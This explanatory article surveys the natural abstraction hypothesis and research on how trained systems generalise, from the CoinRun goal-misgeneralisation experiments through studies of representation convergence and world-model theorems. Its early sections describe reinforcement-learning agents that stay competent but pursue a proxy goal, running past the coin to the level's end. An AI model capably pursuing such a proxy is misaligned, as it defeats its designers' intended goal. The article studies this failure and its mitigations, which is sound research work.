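# The natural abstraction hypothesis as a predictor of how goals and capabilities generalise

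## Two ways a trained system can generalise

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has good compact summaries and that most learners converge on roughly the same ones. It comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. Part of its appeal is that it might help predict how a machine learning system generalises, meaning how it behaves when people use it in situations that its training did not cover. Researchers have no settled method for predicting this.

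A system's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training and how often each one comes up. A distribution shift is a change from that distribution to another. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a program that answers questions about weather reports. In training, the temperatures in the reports average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C. Then reports start to arrive from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C and the standard deviation is 4°C. Some shifts are harder to spot because every object stays as common as before, and the only change is that two of them no longer occur together.

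Capability generalisation means that a system stays competent under distribution shift, whatever goal it pursues. Goal generalisation means that it keeps pursuing the intended goal. Either can happen without the other. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent but pursues a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. Before these terms were in use, Paul Christiano was already separating "benign" failures, where a system flounders, from "malign" ones, where it capably pursues the wrong thing, in 2018 (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*). At that time, the case for malign failures was theoretical, and none had been demonstrated.

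### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The one that later researchers keep returning to uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that bring more reward. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. The agent was a neural network that took the screen's pixels as input. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising routes. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

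For the test, the team put the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. Its goal had not generalised along with its skills. The reward was correct, since the agent had been rewarded only for coins throughout. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a capability failure in the same game, in which changing the contrast of the picture made the agent's skills break down.

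An agent that heads right will touch some coins by accident, so its success rate alone is hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, and the team attributed the difference to the agent's better dodging. In one level they watched, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained their own CoinRun agent with a different algorithm, made the coin invisible, and found that the agent earned almost exactly the same reward. In the original experiments, the agents of Langosco and colleagues missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to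 coins would have, so they may have kept a weak tendency to move towards it.

A small change to the training levels reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. When just 2% of levels had them, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues made an even milder change, letting the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent collected coins wherever they were. So the network was able to learn the intended goal. Other games needed larger changes. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept using location as a guide until the region in which the cheese could appear had grown quite large.

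"Goal" has a weak meaning here. Shah and colleagues ask only that the behaviour look like a good solution to some task, and they explicitly do not require the network to contain a representation of a goal. They do require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how probable the agent's path τ would be if the agent was steering towards some reward, p_agt(τ), with how probable it would be if the agent was reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules, p_dev(τ). Low reward together with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world the test worked well, giving a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a policy that got lost.

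The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the conclusion is based on the agent's observed behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that in real settings the wrong goal may often lead to a failure of capability as well, which makes goal failures and capability failures hard to tell apart.

### What the training data leave open

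The training rewards don't explain why the agent learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, because both goals required the same moves and earned the same points in all 100,000 training levels. Shah and colleagues point out that in general, two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which setting training produces depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

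There were more than two candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. If the agent's goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there. It reached the wall 114 times and each time went through and kept moving right. The network had two outputs, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, even though they were trained on the same levels with the same reward.

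Friedl and colleagues state this point as a lemma. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, for every distribution used in training, the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. If the two goals diverge badly somewhere outside training, a training method that may return any agent competent in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma nearly restates the problem, but it shows where a solution could come from, because it assumes that the method may return *any* competent agent. Real training methods are more selective. The behaviour that Langosco and colleagues found was consistent across several random seeds, so something was steering the agents towards it, and a predictive theory would have to describe that influence.

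Including training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy may not prevent misgeneralisation, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out when it might fail. Let the total reward in a level run from 0 to 1, and let a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that follows the proxy in those levels and acts perfectly in all others loses at most α on average. If training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it can still produce such an agent. With 2% of levels, the loss is at most 0.02, which an imprecise training run could easily fail to correct. In CoinRun, however, 2% was enough to prevent most of the misgeneralisation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers what can happen and deliberately leaves out inductive bias.

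The same team recommends training against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the agent is following a proxy, these levels will expose it. The team proves that an idealised version of this method is robust to goal misgeneralisation. In their experiments, existing versions did better than standard training but still failed in some cases. The method also requires designers to create the revealing situations before deployment and score them correctly, and when they can't, they have to predict how the agent will generalise.

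Rules of thumb about which features an agent will prefer do not carry over well between experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 runs, so colour beat shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than a hundred maze agents to pursue coloured shapes, also using convolutional networks and the same learning algorithm, and found that shape tended to beat colour. They also found that goals from an early stage of training persisted through a later one. Their small mathematical model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy within their toy world. But it relies on the colours and shapes that the experimenters built in as features.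 For a system that learns from raw experience, a theory would also have to predict which features the system will pick out.

### Abstractions and information

From here on, an abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and discards the rest. In the version of CoinRun that *Understanding RL Vision* covers, the network receives each frame as 12,288 numbers, three colour values for each of 64 by 64 pixels. "There is a coin just ahead" and "The level ends here" are both abstractions of such a frame. The first is enough to predict what happens if the character walks on, and it leaves out the scenery.

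A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it remained latent until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. Abstractions often enter a model in this way. The network receives only pixels, and the coin would explain why a patch of them moves together.

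Two quantities from information theory measure how much information such a summary keeps. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about a variable X, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X, where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. If a coin is equally likely to be in any of a level's eight columns, its position has 3 bits of entropy, and a hint that reveals which half of the level the coin is in has 1 bit of mutual information with that position.

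In the original training levels, the location of the level's end determined the location of the coin, so the remaining entropy was zero. When 2% of the levels have a randomly placed coin, whether a given level is one of them has an entropy of only about 0.14 bits, which was enough to change the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues also needed little information. Their algorithm compared the original levels with unrewarded footage from 50 levels in which the coin had moved, and it produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person can choose between them by looking at a typical image for each, which provides one bit of information. After further training towards the coin candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent. So a small amount of evidence can decide between "coin" and "end of level" once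 both are candidates. Whether the right candidates appear depends on which concepts the learner has.

A theory of which concepts learners form might help predict which goal and which skills will carry over. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different learners form the same concepts. If it is right, knowing those concepts would narrow the possibilities before anyone ran a test.

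## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which announced a project to test it. He split it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself contains all the information that is relevant far away.
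- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

A natural abstraction is one that a wide range of learners would come to use. In the hypothesis, "far away" can mean distant in space, much later in time, or at the other end of a long chain of causes. Wentworth considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims that need testing in the real world. He hoped to prove theorems about convergence, though he wasn't yet sure what those theorems should be.

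### A gas and a gear

A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules. Suppose they bounce off one another like frictionless billiard balls. The collisions quickly scramble the molecules' positions and velocities, but the number of molecules N, the volume of the box V and the total energy E stay the same. Only these three numbers help predict the state of the gas much later. They are equivalent to the more familiar temperature T, pressure P and volume V. In a gas of single atoms, such as helium, E = (3/2)NkT and PV = NkT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. These equations let us calculate T and P from N, V and E, or N and E from T, P and V.

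A metal gear consists of huge numbers of atoms. In *Anatomy of a Gear*, Wentworth points out that a single number, the gear's rotation speed, summarises everything about their motions that matters for predicting anything far away. The gear's atoms affect the motions of huge numbers of atoms elsewhere in the gearbox only through this speed.

Wentworth sees the same pattern across the sciences. Countless things might affect how fast a sled slides down a hill, from its weight to the phase of the moon, but controlling perhaps a dozen of them is enough to get a consistent speed. His examples mostly come from physics and engineering, where good summaries are easiest to find; the social sciences have far fewer.

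### Universality and redundancy

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, divided the hypothesis more finely. They treat it as background that the world allows good summaries at all, since hardly anyone disputes some version of this. The rest they separate into two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is about learners, or "cognitive systems", which include animals, people and machine learning models. It has four parts:

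- 1a. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One system may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.
- 1b. The abstractions that they use are roughly discrete. They are separate concepts, without a continuous range of slightly different ones in between.
- 1c. Most general-purpose systems can learn the same abstractions. An advanced AI might have concepts that people lack, but people could pick them up unless they were too complex for a human brain.
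- 1d. Humans and machine learning models both use natural abstractions, though neither has to use all of them.

The redundant information hypothesis is a proposal for describing natural abstractions mathematically:

- 2a. Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which is information that one can get from many different parts of a system. Any small patch of a gear is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear is turning, but not to work out the velocity of an atom on the far side.
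- 2b. There are two ways to make "redundant" precise. Resampling redraws parts of the system at random, given the other parts, and checks what information survives. A minimal latent variable is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent of one another for anyone who knows it.
- 2c. Most information in our universe is not redundant. If most of it were, 2a would exclude very little.
- 2d. The main reasons for this are locality, noise and chaos.

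Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Learners might share concepts that redundancy doesn't correctly describe, or redundancy might correctly describe the information available in the world while different learners form different concepts from it. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident in 2b than in most of the other claims. They concluded that the evidence for universality came from examples and intuition, because no theorem yet implied any form of it.

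It's also unclear exactly which learners universality covers. Wentworth's working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". That would include animal brains, which evolved in small steps, and neural networks, which training adjusts a little at a time.

### Why most information is useless at a distance

Wentworth gives an argument from locality in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview. Because nothing travels faster than light, things interact directly only with what is near them in space and time, so any influence on something distant has to pass through what lies in between. At each step, noise from other sources mixes in and some of the information is lost. If a signal lost a tenth of its information at every step, only about 0.5% would be left after 50 steps. Information that lasts over long distances must therefore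 pass from step to step almost perfectly.

Chaos makes the loss much faster. Suppose a row of billiard balls, each 3 cm in radius, have their centres 66 cm apart. If a player strikes the first ball at a slightly wrong angle, it hits the second off-centre, and the second sets off at a worse angle. At this size and spacing, each collision multiplies a small error by about ten, so an error of a millionth of a degree grows to about one degree after six collisions. The molecules of a gas collide far more often than this, so even very precise measurements of their positions soon become useless. A measurement of the total energy stays useful, because collisions do not amplify an error in it.

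*Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* illustrates the point with a function that has a million binary inputs and one binary output, drawn at random from all such functions. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the inputs typically has less than 10⁻¹⁵ of a bit of information about the output, so they can hardly do better than guess. Almost all functions with many inputs behave like this, so a quantity that remains predictable from incomplete information is unusual. The essay concludes that even a superintelligence would track the same conserved quantities of a gas as a human scientist, because its measurements would also have limited precision.

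The main link between redundancy and universality is that if noise and chaos destroy most information before it reaches any learner, then learners with very different goals have to work with what is left. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movements of individual hairs on the cat have no effect that the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction do. The same would be true if the mouse had some other goal.

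How much information survives depends on where the learner is. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has erased it by the time it could reach another galaxy. Chan, Lang and Jenner think most interesting abstractions belong to middle distances, like a few feet from the gear, whereas the theorems mostly concern the limit of infinite distance. Direction can matter too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, described a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that different directions could give different abstractions. He also said that the framework did not yet handle mathematical concepts, such as a group in algebra, even though they seem very natural.

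### Snow, mixtures and whales

Someone who has always lived on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. This is compatible with universality, which only requires learners to have subsets of the same abstractions, depending on what they have encountered. Chan, Lang and Jenner expect that this person would need very few examples of snow to learn the concept. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay from 2024, describes what real counterevidence would look like. If a man from an isolated island moved to a city, became a programmer and used a laptop for ten hours a day, but still had no concept of a laptop, that would suggest that "laptop" is not a natural abstraction.

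Mixed quantities are a harder case. Let ω be a gear's rotation speed and T its temperature, and consider aω + bT, which gives a continuous range of quantities as the numbers a and b vary. All of them are functions of redundant information, since any patch of the gear is enough to estimate both ω and T, but they make poor concepts. If a and b are both 1, a gear that turns 10 times a second at 30°C has the same value as one that turns 20 times a second at 20°C, so the value alone is not enough to predict how fast the next gear will turn. Redundancy does not exclude such mixtures, so discreteness has to be a separate claim. In 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner found no mathematical result that supported it. They also expect it to hold only roughly, because slightly different versions of a concept may suit different learners.

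The best argument for discreteness comes from how children learn words. A child can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. Wentworth notes that a million-bit picture can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and a brute-force learner that considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need about that many labelled examples. Children must therefore begin with a much smaller set of candidate meanings. This is good evidence that people share such a set, but weaker evidence about neural networks, since people also share a brain design.

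Concepts differ between cultures and academic fields. Some biblical texts seem to describe whales as fish, and biologists now classify them as mammals. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth answers that a concept is like a cluster of similar things with no sharp edge, and that whales are near the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Thinking of a whale as a fish helps predict its body shape, while thinking of it as a mammal helps predict its metabolism and genes. An engineer who studies swimming and a geneticist could therefore group the same animals differently without either being wrong. Wentworth thinks that if a word had no natural abstraction behind it, people would constantly confuse each other when they used it.

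Navigation fits the hypothesis less well. Some traditional navigators in the Pacific tracked their progress between two islands by picturing how a third, sometimes an imaginary one, moved relative to the stars. Western anthropologists, who were used to maps, had great difficulty understanding the method, even though both groups had human brains and were thinking about the same task. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the two groups chose different abstractions from the same set, and that the anthropologists did eventually understand. But if every disagreement can be explained this way, the hypothesis predicts very little.

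*Abstractions are not Natural* supports this objection with a thought experiment. Two agents play a game on a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels, and both have to use short programs. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so it would probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The other earns points for a black square in the middle and a white rim, and would have no use for those concepts. The essay concludes that when learners share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals.

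Wentworth replied that the goals can differ as long as they reward fairly general-purpose abilities and the learner acquires those abilities. Different senses matter less as learners become more capable. Humans, for example, cannot see infrared or radio waves but have useful concepts of both. A learner could also avoid abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, and he expects any reasoning that is correct and needs little computation to use natural abstractions. Weak or narrow learners may use only a few of them. He wrote that a lack of convergence between general-purpose learners with different goals would count against the hypothesis, as would learners that drew on a continuum of abstractions. This makes the hypothesis testable, but it also means that the hypothesis is least useful for narrow systems such as the CoinRun agent,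 which had learned to play only one game.

The hypothesis resembles the philosophical doctrine of natural kinds, which holds that some categories reflect real structure in the world and are not just human conventions. But philosophers dispute whether artefacts can be natural kinds, whereas "car" is probably a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree". The hypothesis also predicts that many different learners will find and use the same categories. The doctrine makes no such prediction, because the world could have objectively correct categories that most learners never found or needed.

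### What a prediction about generalisation needs

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker alternative to Wentworth's hypothesis, based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, but squid, which have no backbone, evolved a very different shape. Similarly, learners may share concepts because they face similar pressures. This agreement may break down when the pressures or the design of the learner change, so convergence in training is not enough to predict behaviour elsewhere.

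Image classifiers, for example, generally label ordinary photographs as people do, but a barely visible alteration can make one confidently label an apple as a toaster. The essay describes classifiers that Fort and colleagues trained to give consistent answers when the same image appeared at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so that its white parts looked like snow on a mountain. So networks could learn human-like concepts from the same kind of data, but whether they did depended on their design. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that even the extent of convergence between networks is in dispute.

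Prediction therefore requires the concepts to be discrete as well as shared. If there were a continuous range of concepts between "coin" and "end of the level", all of them would have fitted the original CoinRun levels, and each could have led to different behaviour once the coin moved. With a short list of separate concepts, a researcher can work out how an agent pursuing each one would behave in the new situation. Goals could still vary continuously, because an agent could care about both the coin and the end of the level in any proportion. The weak tendency towards coins in some of the original agents may have come from such a mixture.

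The system must also use the concepts when it acts. Even if general-purpose learners can learn every natural abstraction, a particular network may not have learned a given one, or may not use it to choose its actions. For example, the CoinRun network could have learned to pursue the coin, but the original agent mostly ran past it.

Finally, researchers have to list the concepts before the test. If the redundant information hypothesis is right, they might eventually be able to calculate the concepts from the environment. Otherwise, they can start from human concepts, which requires human-compatibility but none of the mathematics. For CoinRun, this would give a reasonable list, including "coin", "wall", "enemy" and "right". Whichever goal the agent pursues, its skill at dodging enemies in a new level depends on whether its concept of an enemy still works there.

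## Why capabilities would carry over to new situations

After the coin moved, the CoinRun agent went on dodging enemies and clearing obstacles. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests an explanation that should apply to capable systems in general. It has three premises:

- Stability: the high-level regularities that held in training also hold in the new situation.
- Representation: a learner that trains on varied tasks comes to represent those regularities.
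- Use: the learner computes its skills from that representation.

If all three are true, the skills should carry over. In CoinRun, jumps and enemies worked the same way wherever the coin was. If the network represented how they worked and chose its moves accordingly, it would still have jumped well after the coin was moved.

The hypothesis mostly concerns representation. If capable learners converge on the same summaries, their skills should survive any change that leaves those summaries valid, as long as they can still recognise the familiar regularities in new input. Changing the contrast broke the CoinRun agent's skills without changing the rules of the game, presumably because the network no longer recognised what was on the screen.

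### Do the regularities still hold?

The laws of physics seem to be the same everywhere, but learners mostly rely on summaries that hold only under certain conditions. PV = NkT describes helium gas in boxes of any ordinary size, so a learner that represents this equation can make predictions about a box it has never encountered. At normal pressure, helium becomes a liquid at about −269°C and the equation stops working. The atoms still follow the same laws, but predicting the liquid's behaviour takes a different equation.

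Regularities that depend on people change faster than those that don't. A program that learned weekday office occupancy from 2019 data would have been badly wrong in April 2020. Many shifts are milder, such as when a program starts receiving weather reports from hotter countries. Stability is the easiest of the premises to test, because people can often check whether a regularity still holds without looking inside the system.

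### Convergence between networks

Representation is harder to check, because nobody can directly read off what a large network represents. One indirect approach is to compare networks. If networks with different designs and training data group things in the same way, they may all have learned the world's structure. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training objectives and whether they learn from images or text.

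A network turns each input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and inputs it treats as similar get vectors that are close together. To compare a vision model with a language model, the team used images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest vectors in the vision model, and for its caption, the ten other captions with the closest vectors in the language model. They then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared on both lists. If a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption have three of their ten neighbours in common, they score 0.3. With 1,024 pairs, the average score is 1 if the two models agree completely and about 0.01 if they are unrelated.

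Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, but the similarity scores reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another. The models that did well on many test tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weak ones varied more.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that different networks learn similar representations mainly because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so each added task narrows the choice. It also proposes that larger networks are better at finding the best solution, and that networks in general favour simple ones. The argument covers only systems that perform many tasks, because a special-purpose system may find a shortcut that has little to do with the rest of reality.

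Huh and colleagues also showed mathematically that networks would converge in an idealised world. Some networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, such a network makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]. The ratio in brackets is how often they occur together compared with how often they would by chance. If snow and mountains each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear in 0.1%, the ratio is 10. In the idealised world, every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. The ratio is therefore the same for images as for sentences, so a network that learns from either ends up with the same similarities.

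Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some sentences have no obvious picture, so the derivation does not apply directly to actual models. But one check on real data supported it. Similarities between colours were roughly the same whether derived from images or from text, and both roughly matched human perception.

### How much do the networks agree?

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that on several common measures, networks with longer vectors get higher scores even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 30 layers give 900 comparisons and two of 60 layers give 3,600, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score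 by chance. The team corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeating the comparison, and counting only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On linear CKA, a standard measure of how similarly two networks arrange their vectors overall, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things they represent as alike, but not on how far apart they place them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast between these measures is hard to interpret, because they differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

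Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that two models may pick the same neighbour in a small collection only because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model can match a photograph of a car with a car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same model of car. When the team enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

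As the collection grew, agreement between the image and text models held steady only when the neighbourhood stayed at 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 pictures out of 15 million. Both models group cars together but arrange the cars within that group differently. More detailed captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at between 100 and 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend, in which more able models agreed more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. They found that the correlation between language models' scores on a general-knowledge test and their agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was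 still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. They found no significant correlation for a test of mathematical reasoning. But they used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their results are about coarse agreement and don't explain the collapse at finer scales.

These results still have no agreed interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that two networks can agree by one criterion and disagree by another.

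Agreement on coarse categories gives the capability argument some support, mainly for tasks that need little detail. A robot needs little more than the category "car" to keep away from cars. To judge from a car's position whether it is about to pull out, the robot needs finer detail, and the evidence for convergence is much weaker at that level.

### The shared-data objection

Networks may agree because they learn from the same human-made data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and their captions describe what they find worth mentioning. Koepke and colleagues say overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement about broad categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people.

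The reason networks agree matters most in unfamiliar situations. If they agree because of the structure of the world, their agreement should extend to things people have never recorded, but it may not if it comes from human choices about what to record. Comparing vision models with language models cannot settle which explanation is right, because both learn from human records.

Networks trained on the same data can still learn different representations or generalise differently. *Natural Abstractions* describes work by McCoy, Min and Linzen, who found that different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to later tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on problems from group theory and found that they learned different representations, even when they had the same design and saw the training data in the same order. These findings make it less likely that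 shared data explain all of the convergence between networks, but they are also evidence against a strong form of universality.

### The world-model theorem

Most of these comparisons use still images and text, whereas many skills depend on knowing what an action will do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in this area. However, a theoretical result addresses what a skilled agent must know.

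Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals has learned a predictive model of its environment. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can fully observe the current one, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. They also assumed that the probability P of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s does not depend on earlier states or actions and does not change over time.

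Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Someone who knows only what the agent would do for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

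If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and about 0.05 for n = 201. Agents that can handle longer sequences must therefore have more accurate models.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent can achieve its goal by getting the door to open either more than r times in 100 pulls or at most r times, but it has to commit to one of these with its first move. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If it switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches about 70, the lever works about 70% of the time.

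Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes does not need such a model. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

The theorem rules out one way the argument could fail, which is that a system could have broad skill without knowing how its environment works. But it assumes broad competence, so it cannot show that a system will be competent in a new situation. It also assumes that P never changes, so the only new thing the agent faces is a goal. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including which variables cause which. Their proof of the theorem requires a fully observable environment, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial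 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove.

The theorem also does not establish the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it guarantees probabilities for individual states but does not require the agent to compress them into a few high-level summaries. It does not show whether the agent uses the model to choose its actions either.

### Do networks use the regularities?

Similarity scores cannot show how a network uses what it represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends studying representations through the tasks they serve. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took this approach with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law for the gravitational force between two bodies, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses,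 r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many other problems.

The team trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen (R² > 0.9999). The team then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. A network that used Newton's law to predict orbits should have needed little more than this to predict the forces, but the transformer's force predictions were poor.

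In a larger version of the experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a formula-searching program to find the law that best fitted the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the program was applied to predictions from a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb.

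Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. They almost always predicted legal moves, but when one was trained further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong and the set of legal moves right. It had apparently kept just enough information for its original task. Even so, the original training helped with new tasks. A transformer that had learned to predict moves could then learn to tell which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. So a skill can carry over to some extent even when the network's summary of the situation is incomplete.

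A model can also know a law and fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models from 2025 the positions of a planet in each of five solar systems and ten true values of the force, without telling them what the values represented. The models had learned from large amounts of text about physics, but most of their predictions were poor. This was a small test, and today's models are much more capable.

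In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure partly to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

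Given 100 past positions, the network encoded the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Given only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. So the same type of network could learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how many past positions it was given. The Keplerian version predicted orbits more accurately.

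The Keplerian network did well by the standard of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The shape and orientation of an ellipse stay the same throughout an undisturbed orbit, much as the energy of an isolated gas does, so they are useful for predicting the distant future. But if a heavy planet passes close by, the ellipse changes, whereas Newton's law still holds. A network that relied on ellipses could handle new orbits of the familiar kind but fail after such an encounter. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to cope better with situations unlike its training, though they present this as speculation. Their measurements also show only that a network encodes a quantity, not that it uses it.

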